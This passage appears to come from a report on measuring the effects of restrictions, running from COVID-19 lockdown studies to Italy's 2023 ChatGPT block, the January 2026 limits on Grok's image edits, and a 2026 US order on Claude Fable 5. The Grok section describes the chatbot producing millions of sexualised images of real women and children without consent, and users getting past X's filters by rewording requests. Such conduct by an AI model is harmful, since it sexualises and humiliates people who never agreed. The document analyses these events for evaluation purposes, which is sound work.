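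In Goolsbee and Syverson's simplest comparison of businesses with and without a lockdown order, the order seemed to cut visits by about half. They then compared businesses within the same commuting zone, an area where people live and work, in the same week but on opposite sides of a county or state border. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, while nearby Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not. The estimated effect dropped to a little over 7 per cent. Goolsbee and Syverson conclude that the orders explain only about 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell, and that people mostly stayed away because they were afraid of infection. Visits fell further where more people had died of COVID-19, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones.

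Callaway and Li used Google's data on trips to shops and leisure venues. By 21 March, these trips had fallen by 39 per cent in the ten states that never issued a lockdown order, and by 43 per cent in the eight states that acted first.

The 7-point figure may somewhat underestimate the orders' full effect. If Illinois's order also persuaded people in Davenport that the danger was real, the comparison would subtract that effect along with the fear they already had. The study also measures visits to businesses rather than infections, and an order that prevented a few large gatherings could have reduced infections by more than it reduced shopping trips. Still, a company that announces a restriction after a widely reported scandal should expect some users to change their behaviour because of the scandal alone, including users the restriction doesn't cover.

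Anticipation of a lockdown can also distort these comparisons. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus note that residents of Madrid and Liverpool made extra trips to supermarkets and pharmacies just before their lockdowns, which could have raised the earlier case counts and made the lockdowns look more effective. Goolsbee and Syverson looked for a similar rush in the United States by estimating visits in the week before each order, and found none. They also found that customers did not start travelling further to shop, as they would have if many were crossing into areas without an order.

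### Bundled measures and open borders

Governments rarely introduced a stay-at-home order alone. Spain encouraged distancing, closed schools and banned public events within a few days of its lockdown, while Liverpool's schools stayed open during the period that Goodman-Bacon and Marcus compare. They conclude that Liverpool is probably not a good comparison for Madrid. Fowler and colleagues describe their estimates as the combined effect of stay-at-home orders and the other local measures that usually came with them.

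Comparing similar neighbours doesn't necessarily solve this. Lyu and Wehby (2020), in *Comparison of Estimated Rates of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in Border Counties*, found that case rates in Iowa's border counties rose relative to those in Illinois after Illinois issued its order. But Illinois had also closed its schools on 17 March, more than two weeks before Iowa did, so the difference in cases could come from the order, the earlier school closure or both.

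Infections cross borders, so Spain's restrictions could have reduced infections in England too. On 11 March 2020, about 3,000 football supporters travelled from Spain to Liverpool for a match. Within a week, the authorities had cancelled a match between Real Madrid and Manchester City. When a restriction also helps the comparison group, the estimated effect is too small. If an AI restriction moved misuse to the comparison group, the estimated effect would usually be too large.

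### Eleven European countries

Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London tried to separate the effects of five measures, including school closures and lockdowns, in 11 European countries. They worked backwards from deaths up to 4 May 2020 to estimate each country's reproduction number over time, according to *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies*. *The coronavirus response* describes two of their results that became famous. They estimated that the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths, and that lockdown had reduced transmission by 81 per cent (75 to 87). The Belgian state reportedly cited the study in court to defend its policies.

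Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that the measures came too close together to identify the individual effects of those other than lockdown. This also makes the estimated 81 per cent reduction in transmission from lockdown less certain. Lockdown usually came last, and the time from infection to death varies by weeks between patients, so the effects of successive measures overlap in the death count. If the real delay was a few days longer than the model assumed, some of the fall attributed to lockdown was due to earlier measures or people's own caution. The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted also assumes that people would not otherwise have changed their behaviour as deaths mounted, which is hard to believe given the American data on shopping trips.

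Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected instead that the reproduction number falls during any epidemic, even without restrictions, because fewer people are left to infect. That is true, but it can explain only a small part of the fall in March 2020, because most people in these countries had not yet had the virus. Voluntary changes in behaviour are a more serious alternative explanation.

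Other estimates give lockdowns a larger role than those changes alone would suggest. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* examined 19 European countries that locked down and found that the reproduction number was clearly above 1 beforehand in 15 of them. Epidemics in those 15 countries were still growing when lockdown began, so lockdown could have done much to slow them. But a reproduction number above 1 may already be falling, as it was in Spain several days before its lockdown.

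### Reviews of the evidence

*Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* (Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2021) checked the design of 36 peer-reviewed studies that tried to measure the effects of COVID-19 policies. It first set aside eight because they were simple before-and-after comparisons and one because it looked at a single point in time. Three reviewers then assessed each of the other 27 and agreed on a rating.

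| Design check | Studies that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Shows the outcome over time in a graph | 20 |
| Allows for a suitable delay between policy and effect | 19 |
| Uses a suitable mathematical form for the trend | 5 |
| Accounts for other changes at the same time | 3 |

Only four studies seemed suitable overall for measuring the effect of a policy, and only one passed all four checks. Most of the researchers handled the delay acceptably but had much more trouble with concurrent changes and with the shape of the counterfactual. Some, for instance, fitted straight lines to case counts that grow exponentially.

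These ratings involve a good deal of judgement. Before discussing the studies, the reviewers agreed little better than chance on whether a study had dealt with concurrent changes, and they gave 45 per cent of the studies a passing grade overall. After discussion, that share fell to 11 per cent. Haber and colleagues also stress that weak studies are not evidence that the policies failed.

Weill, Stigler and colleagues found a similar weakness in research on whether restrictions made people move around less (*Researchers' Degrees-of-Flexibility and the Credibility of Difference-in-Differences Estimates*, 2021). The estimates changed when they made minor adjustments to the standard regression that researchers rarely explore.

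In 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a broader review that is more favourable to lockdowns. *Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19* covered 151 studies of stay-at-home orders, and 119 of them found a substantial benefit. Most of those that measured the reproduction number estimated a reduction of around 50 per cent, but estimates ranged from 6 to 81 per cent.

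The agreement of 119 studies is weaker evidence if many of them share the same error. Most of the research covers national measures in the first year of the pandemic, when people and governments were reacting to the same alarming news. This makes it hard to separate the effect of an order from that of voluntary caution, and repeating a study under the same conditions doesn't remove the problem. The studies also define a stay-at-home order differently, from limits on gatherings and travel to rules that kept people indoors for all but a few purposes, which may explain part of the wide range in their estimates. The orders quite likely reduced transmission, since they reduced contact between people, but the average estimate of 50 per cent probably includes some of the effect of voluntary caution and other measures.

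Haber and colleagues expected better evidence from studies of whole packages of measures and from studies of what happened when governments lifted them, because fewer other things tend to change when measures end. Goolsbee and Syverson studied business visits at both the start and the end of lockdown orders. Visits fell by about 8 per cent when an order began and rose by about 5 per cent when it ended, but the difference in size was not statistically significant.

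## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, 2023: a national restriction with a comparison group

On the evening of Friday 31 March 2023, OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority. Users in France, Austria, Spain and Portugal kept their access, so economists could compare Italians with people in those countries, much as others had compared American counties with and without a stay-at-home order.

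The block lasted four weeks. Its clearest effect came on the first working day, when Italians started searching for ways around it. The effect on their work is less certain and may have lasted only two working days. The economists measured programmers' output rather than the protection of personal data and children, which was the authority's aim.

### The order and the block

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order on 30 March, soon after a data breach at ChatGPT. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the Garante's four objections. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's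 own terms excluded them.

The Garante told OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and to report within 20 days on what it had done to comply. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. According to casilli.fr's *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*, the site stayed open to them until the evening of 31 March, so they had less than a day's public warning, which left little time for an anticipation effect.

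In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI took seven steps by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, and correct or delete false information about them. It also had to ask Italian users their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18. Two further requirements, a plan for proper age verification and a publicity campaign, had later deadlines. OpenAI restored access on 28 April and said it had met the conditions (Fortune, 2023).

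### Two working days in April

The first study appeared while the block was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every action automatically, so there is almost no reporting delay. The two economists collected hourly data on 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France, but their estimates use daily totals.

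Kreitmeir and Raschky's main outcome was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download, on a given day. They used difference-in-differences to compare the Monday and Tuesday before the block with the Monday and Tuesday after it. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the share publishing a release fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, about half the usual daily share of 2.4 per cent. On 5, 6 and 11 April the estimated fall was only 0.3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. They concluded that output had recovered.

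The halving depends on very few releases. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points means roughly 12 fewer of them published a release each day. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 10 per cent to one of about 90 per cent. Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested three other measures of activity and repeated all four for users who listed no organisation. Only one of the eight results was a statistically significant fall. Eight independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

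The recovery is uncertain too, because the interval for the later days still includes a fall of more than 40 per cent. Releases are also an awkward measure of output. A release may contain weeks of work, so a programmer who postponed one from Tuesday to Thursday might have written just as much code.

### Getting around the block

The evidence that Italians tried to evade the block is stronger. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so a user in Italy can appear to be in France. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Google searches for VPNs in Italy with an estimate, based on other European Union countries, of what searches would have been without the block. On Monday 3 April, searches were 52 points above the estimate on Google's 100-point scale. The increase shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points over the working week.

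They also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers. The number of Italians using Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed, but the number using its bridges, which are unlisted and harder for a website to block, rose by nearly 10 per cent and stayed higher all week.

Searches for VPNs probably fell because people had already found one, so the drop doesn't show that they had stopped evading the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time looking for a way around the block, then recovered once they had found it. The timing fits that explanation, but the search and Tor figures cover the whole country, so they don't show whether the programmers who stopped publishing releases were the people installing VPNs.

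### The replacement study

A year later the economists replaced their study with a larger one and reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain from Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after the block. It no longer reported releases separately, but combined them with code changes and other completed work. By this measure the block had no clear effect on Italian users overall.

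Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. This effect also shrank later in the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners lose time on ChatGPT's mistakes because they struggle to spot them, but the researchers can't rule out that the chatbot was a distraction.

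These results depend on the choice of model. The main model allows Italy and the comparison countries to have separate straight-line trends, estimated from only eight days of data. In this model, the number of users closing issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes) falls by about a third. Without the trends, that fall almost disappears, and overall output in Italy shows a significant rise of 5 per cent. Callaway and Li had the same difficulty with American lockdowns, when adding trends for each state reversed the estimated effect.

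Kreitmeir and Raschky also repeated the analysis as if the block had started a week earlier, a test that should have found no effect. Most of the estimates were small, but among less experienced users the measure of accepted changes fell by about half as much as it rose after the real block. Some of that rise could therefore be ordinary week-to-week variation.

### Four weeks of data

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, objected that a few days are too short to judge software development, which moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. They studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. They matched users in Italy with users in the other two countries who had similar profiles and earlier activity. They measured productivity by the number of new projects, code changes and proposed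 changes.

They estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent during the block, then returned to its earlier level. The recovery is evidence that the block caused the fall, because a lasting change unrelated to ChatGPT would not have ended when access came back. Productivity fell by 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found for beginners.

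| Analysis | Comparison countries | Period compared | Estimated effect of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 2 working days before and after | Releases down by half among users listing an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before and after | No clear change overall; less experienced users more productive |
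| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Productivity down 6.4%; new users down 15.2% |

The two studies used different comparison countries, matching and definitions of a beginner, and any of these could help explain why they disagree. The difference in their length doesn't explain it, because Bonabi and colleagues found their largest fall, 7.9 per cent, in the first week of the block, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had data for most of that week.

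Productivity was 2.9 per cent lower in the second week, 0.7 per cent lower in the third and 7.4 per cent lower in the fourth. The effect appears to fade over the first three weeks, but the fourth week does not fit that pattern. That week included Italy's 25 April holiday, which fell on a Tuesday. The model adjusts for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off. Each weekly estimate is also uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the pattern could be noise.

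Another result suggests that the comparison countries did not show exactly what would have happened in Italy without the block. Reviews, bug reports and discussions did not clearly change in Italy during the block, but rose to 9.6 per cent above their earlier level once it ended. Italians also had ChatGPT before the block, so regaining access should only have returned this activity to its earlier level. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for helping others, but this doesn't explain why it had not done so in February, so something else may have changed in Italy in May.

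They also checked whether VPNs had hidden some of the effect by repeating the analysis using only the first week of the block, when they assumed few people would have installed one. The results were similar. But Italians' searches for VPNs rose most on the first working day of the block, so that week was hardly free of evasion.

### Effects that fade before the window opens

If the first study was right about releases, an evaluator who borrowed the lag window of 5 to 11 days from the lockdown studies would have missed the halving and found no clear effect. Counting from 31 March, the halving came on days 3 and 4, after a weekend when few people publish releases anyway. The later days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined, 5, 6 and 11 April, all fall within that window.

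The effect of lockdowns on case counts grew for weeks, so early measurements understated it. An AI restriction may instead have its largest effect on the first day, before users have found a way around it, in which case a late measurement would understate that effect.

An evaluator can allow for both by writing the effect k days after the restriction as

Eₖ = 0 for k < L, and Eₖ = δρᵏ⁻ᴸ for k ≥ L

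L is the response lag, δ is the effect when it first appears, and ρ is the share of the effect that remains from one day to the next. If ρ is 1, the effect is permanent. If it is 0.5, the effect halves every day, and if it is above 1, the effect grows. Most of the before-and-after comparisons of lockdowns allowed for L but had no separate term for fading.

Reporting delays make a brief effect harder to see. Suppose 100 harmful events happen every day, and a restriction halves them for two days before users get around it. If each event is recorded 5 to 11 days later, with every delay equally likely, the daily recorded count falls to about 86 for six days, with one day at about 93 on either side, and then returns to 100. The average reduction over the first four weeks is less than 4 per cent. This problem doesn't affect GitHub's immediate records, but it would affect reports from fraud victims.

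An event study starting on the first day is therefore better than an average over one period. The evaluator should say beforehand which days or weeks matter and whether the effect is likely to grow or fade.

Even a well-measured fade in the block's effect can have two causes. Programmers may have learned to work without ChatGPT while the block still held, or they may have regained access through a VPN, which would mean the block had failed. Their output would look the same either way. The difference matters even more for misuse, because a fraudster who has installed a VPN is still a problem, unlike one who has given up. OpenAI could have checked how many accounts that had always connected from Italy began to connect from abroad after 31 March.

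VPNs can also distort the comparison between countries. The GitHub studies used the location that people gave on their profiles, so an Italian with a French VPN still counted as Italian. A company that sorts misuse reports by internet address would count the same person as French. Its records would show misuse falling in Italy and rising in France even if actual misuse had not changed, and a difference-in-differences estimate would count the shift twice.

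### Privacy and children

None of these results shows whether the order achieved its aims. A fall in programmers' output is a possible harm from the block, and a recovery might mean only that people had evaded it. To judge that, an evaluator would need to know how much personal data OpenAI collected unlawfully, how often ChatGPT made false statements about real people, or how many children used it, before and after the order.

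The block may have mattered most as a way of putting pressure on OpenAI. The company changed its practices within four weeks, and those changes remained after access returned. A study of only the weeks when ChatGPT was unavailable would miss this longer-lasting effect. An evaluation of the changes could start with the age check, which relied on the age that users typed in. The number of people it turned away would be a poor measure of how many children gave a false age, but an anonymous survey of schoolchildren before and after the change could have estimated this.

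France would be a poor comparison for the effect on privacy. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI gave the additional information about its use of data to people across Europe, and in some cases beyond. If that improved privacy in France as well as Italy, comparing the two countries would make the order look less effective than it was.

The Garante announced a block on another chatbot, the Chinese service DeepSeek, on 30 January 2025 (Chiara, 2025). By then Italians could switch to ChatGPT or several other chatbots, so their output could have stayed the same even if they had all stopped using DeepSeek. A study of that block would need to measure DeepSeek use directly, including use through VPNs, and establish what happened to the personal data DeepSeek had already collected.

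## Grok on X, January 2026: two restrictions within a week

On 9 January 2026, the social network X stopped letting non-paying users get images from its chatbot, Grok, by tagging the chatbot's public account. On 14 January it announced a block on using that account to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. Both limits applied worldwide, so affected users could not be compared with unaffected users in another country, as they could when Italians lost ChatGPT and French users kept it.

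Sexualised images from Grok's account almost certainly became much rarer that week. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, about half of the account's images around New Year showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10 per cent. How much each limit contributed is much less clear, and some of the activity may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which neither limit covered.

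### The surge and the two limits

Anyone on X could reply to a photo, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and the edited picture would appear in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that people who wanted such images previously had to find a specialised tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and publish it somewhere else.

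*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times report, traces the surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December, when Elon Musk, the owner of X and of Grok's maker, xAI, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Between then and 8 January, Grok's X account posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many were responses to users who asked it to undress women and children in other people's photos.

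| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3 | Musk warns of consequences for anyone who makes illegal content with Grok |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its data on Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 12 | Malaysia has also blocked Grok; the British media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation |
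| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces the block on revealing edits of real people |

Most of these dates come from AI Forensics, although LexisNexis dates Indonesia's action two days earlier. Sources also differ by a day on when X imposed each of its two restrictions, probably because of time zones.

The first limit was narrower than it sounded, because non-subscribers could still edit images on X's website or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app (TechSpot, 2026). They could also use the standalone Grok app without paying, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

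The second limit covered subscribers too. X also said it would block such images throughout Grok on X, not just from the public account, in countries where they were illegal. The Verge found that people in the United Kingdom, one of those countries, could still undress real women in photos on X, often by rewording the request.

### Three counts from before the limits

Three estimates of the scale of the abuse appeared in January, and the highest is 70 per cent above the lowest.

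| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Images an hour | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, about 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 | 85% |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 8,300 | 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 11,400 | 65% |

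The newspaper got the total number of images from an analytics company, Tweet Binder. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1–7 January, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked some of the results by hand. Sexual images of women made up 41 per cent of the sample. Applied to the total, that share gives 1.8 million images over the nine days, which the reporters call a conservative estimate.

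The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It found 12,995 such images and estimated from them that about 3 million of the full 4.6 million were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

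Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million. With a random sample of 20,000, the Center's total should be accurate to within about 30,000 images either way, if its classifier was right. (Its estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it is based on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.) The Center's two extra days also explain little of the gap, because they came before the surge and added only about 200,000 images of any kind.

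Most of the gap arises because the teams counted different groups of people. The Independent reports that almost two million of the Center's images showed women, which is close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. In *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google vision model to classify an earlier sample of 20,000 images, from 25 December to 1 January. The report found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people were women. All three teams therefore found that sexualised images of women made up a little over 40 per cent of the account's output, although they used different classifiers and somewhat different definitions.

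Oh's count of 6,700 images an hour (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026) is the lowest, even though Oh's share of 85 per cent (Nolan, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, 2026) is the highest. Together, they imply that Grok's account was posting about 7,900 images an hour, while the newspaper's figures imply an average of 20,400. Oh may have picked a quiet day, but X's head of product reported record engagement that week, so Oh's data more likely included only some of the account's posts.

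Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found a far lower rate of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. An evaluator who used Copyleaks for the "before" figure and Oh for the "after" would conclude that abuse had grown more than a hundredfold in under a week. Some of that growth was real, but Copyleaks and Oh were also counting different things in different parts of the stream of posts.

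None of these teams could check consent, so their totals include some pictures that people requested of themselves. These were probably a small minority, since Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of the replies tagging Grok came from someone other than the original poster.

### What researchers measured afterwards

No published count from after 9 January repeats any of the three estimates. Conger and colleagues report that the first limit significantly reduced the number of images from Grok's account, but that covers images of every kind. The two AI Forensics measurements come closest to a before-and-after comparison because they cover the same category. However, the brief doesn't give the January sample size, and a share alone doesn't show how many images there were.

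In the largest study of the following months, Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They found 50,041 with a generated image they could still examine. In 1,526 of these (3.05 per cent), a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had produced it. The share falls to 2.94 per cent without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

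The Center's 65 per cent and this 3 per cent cannot be used to calculate a fall, because the two studies used different criteria. The Center counted any picture of a person in swimwear, whatever the user had asked for. The Delft team required an explicit request, an intimate result and confirmation by a human reviewer. The team's AI model had flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3 per cent, and the reviewer rejected more than four in ten of them.

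The team could not retrieve the pictures from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users had deleted them or X had removed them for breaking its rules. If all those pictures had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8 per cent. Fontana and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same, because they have no comparable data from before the limits.

A researcher could still fix this by applying the Delft team's model and review to the images Bouchaud collected in December and the requests that produced them. Errors in the method would then affect both periods in roughly the same way. If the method missed a fifth of abusive images in each period, both counts would be too low but the percentage fall would be correct.

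The two samples also suggest that people were using the account for images much less by late February. At least a quarter of the posts that tagged Grok in Bouchaud's sample asked for an image, while only 2.5 per cent of the conversations in the Delft sample contained an image Grok had made. The size of the drop is uncertain because one study counted requests and the other counted images.

### Dividing the credit

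Grok's images appear in public almost as soon as it makes them, so any effect of a restriction shows up in an image count within hours. The lag window of 5 to 11 days from the lockdown studies would be far too long here. Counted from the first restriction on 9 January, it would run from 14 to 20 January, when the second restriction was already in force, so an evaluator would credit the first restriction with the effect of both.

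The best days for measuring the first limit alone are 10 to 12 January, but even those may reflect some of the second limit's effect. CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that by 14 January, CNN journalists and Copyleaks had noticed that Grok's account had "in recent days" stopped fulfilling some requests and was toning down others, even for subscribers. X was apparently adding filters before it announced them. AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13–14 January, so the low share it found probably reflects those filters. An evaluator who placed the trend break at the announcement might find the share already low and conclude that the second limit had done nothing.

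The two limits also worked in different ways. The number of revealing images is

N = V × s

where V is the number of images from Grok's account and s is the share that show people in minimal attire. The paid limit mainly reduces V, and the filters mainly reduce s. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22 per cent of the images before the first limit and virtually all of them afterwards.

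Before the limits, 53 out of every 100 images showed people in minimal attire. If subscribers carried on as before and nobody new signed up, the paid limit would leave 22 images, about 12 of them revealing. Filters that cut the revealing share to 10 per cent would then leave about 2 revealing images. The paid limit would have removed 41 revealing images and the filters 10. If X had introduced the filters first, they would have removed 43 and the paid limit only 8.

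Whichever restriction comes first is credited with most of the reduction, because there are more images for it to remove. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting each effect as a percentage of the images left when that restriction is applied. In this example, the paid limit cuts revealing images by 78 per cent and the filters cut them by 81 per cent, in either order.

The real percentages could be quite different. Some free users may have paid to continue. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, so subscribers may have produced a disproportionate amount of the abuse. But X has subscribers' card details, and some may have become more careful once they were the only people using the feature. In that case, the share would have fallen because of the first limit, not the filters. Measuring the share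 on 10 or 11 January would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The surge might also have faded on its own, like the artificial burst of infections that Santamaría and Hortal added to the Madrid data. A craze that multiplies the number of images by 14 in just over a week can also end quickly. Public anger, Musk's threat and the investigations could have discouraged users too. These pressures probably also led X to introduce the limits, so they would have been strongest just when the limits took effect. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia removed some users that week, although others may have used VPNs, as Italians did in 2023.

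Even so, each limit had an effect that fading interest can't easily explain. A general loss of interest would have reduced requests from both free users and subscribers, but verified users went from making 22 per cent of the images to making nearly all of them. The paid limit clearly stopped most free users from making images through the public account. With the filters in place, Copyleaks found that subscribers were less likely to get an image when they asked for one, and that likelihood doesn't depend on how many people asked. Nobody can say how many images there would have been in the second half of January without either limit.

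The fall in minimal attire may also exaggerate the filters' benefit, because X designed them to block the kind of clothing AI Forensics was measuring. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the Delft sample, only 5.2 per cent of the abusive conversations involved a change into swimwear, while 54.1 per cent involved a more sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. A measure based on bikinis and underwear could miss some of these images. An evaluator needs an outcome that covers the harm of sexualising someone without their consent.

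### Moving to the app and the website

All the counts of posts from Grok's public account leave out its app and website, where people could make images in private. AI Forensics reported that users there could produce far more explicit material than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The overwhelming majority of the 2,000 user conversations it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, presented these findings as evidence that the problem had continued after the second restriction.

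Reporters found the same when they tested Grok. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked the chatbot to sexualise photos, often telling it that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Malwarebytes. With so few prompts, the drop from 82 to 67 per cent could easily be chance. Rival systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

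These results show that people could still make such images, but not that the limits led anyone to switch to the app or website. xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website since August 2025, and Wired and AI Forensics reported on explicit images from the site on 7 January, two days before the first limit. Without a count from before the limits, nobody outside the company can tell whether use of the app and website then rose. xAI could check whether people who lost access to images through the public account began requesting them in the app over the next few days.

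Some users may have switched to other companies' tools. Oh estimated that the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. If 1 per cent of the 6,700 images an hour from Grok's account had moved to those sites, their output would have nearly doubled. A shift of that size would be easy to see in a count of images on those sites, but it would offset very little of the fall on X.

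If users moved from public replies to a private app, harm could still fall, because images made in the app don't automatically appear beneath the victim's own post. But victims would be less likely to find out about the images. Complaints could then fall faster than the number of images, and an evaluator who relied on complaints would overestimate the effect of the limits.

### Complaints, investigations and old images

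Complaints also arrive much later than the images they concern. Neither restriction removed the images Grok had already posted. Bouchaud found that most of the prohibited images were still on X in early January, and victims told Nolan that X had not answered their reports. People could keep finding, sharing and reporting those images for months, so complaints could rise in late January even if Grok had stopped making new images. Sorting complaints by the date of the image, rather than the date of the report, would largely solve this problem. German researchers similarly sorted COVID-19 cases by the date of infection.

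Official findings take longer still. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom's investigation reached its decision stage only in October 2026, by which time Grok was under new restrictions. A European Union ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Anyone using prosecutions or regulators' rulings to judge the January limits would also have to account for these later changes.

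X holds the records that could settle much of this, but in late 2025 it refused the Delft team's request for data. On 8 January the European Commission ordered the company to keep its internal data on Grok until the end of 2026. If those data include daily requests and images from the public account, the app and the website, investigators could apply the same classifier to samples from before 9 January, from 10 to 12 January and from the weeks after the second limit.

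## Limits on Claude Fable 5 and the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest AI model, Claude Fable 5. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 had been out for three days. It came back on 1 July.

In the autumn, British officials reported a marked rise in cyberattacks by people using AI, and reports of data breaches in Japan multiplied. The June suspension probably had little to do with either, because it had ended two months before the rise British officials described, and the attackers seem to have relied largely on other models. It is harder to judge the effects of two lasting limits, the filters that block hacking requests to Fable 5 and Anthropic's policy of letting only vetted organisations use Mythos 5, a version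 with fewer safeguards. Grok's pictures appeared in public almost at once, but a break-in can stay hidden for weeks, and the victim often can't tell which AI model the attacker used.

### What the government restricted

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, but certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry went automatically to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Only a small group of organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

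Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, issued the order in a letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order rested on two legal powers. The department can put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It can also require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The department had never treated using a model over the internet as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

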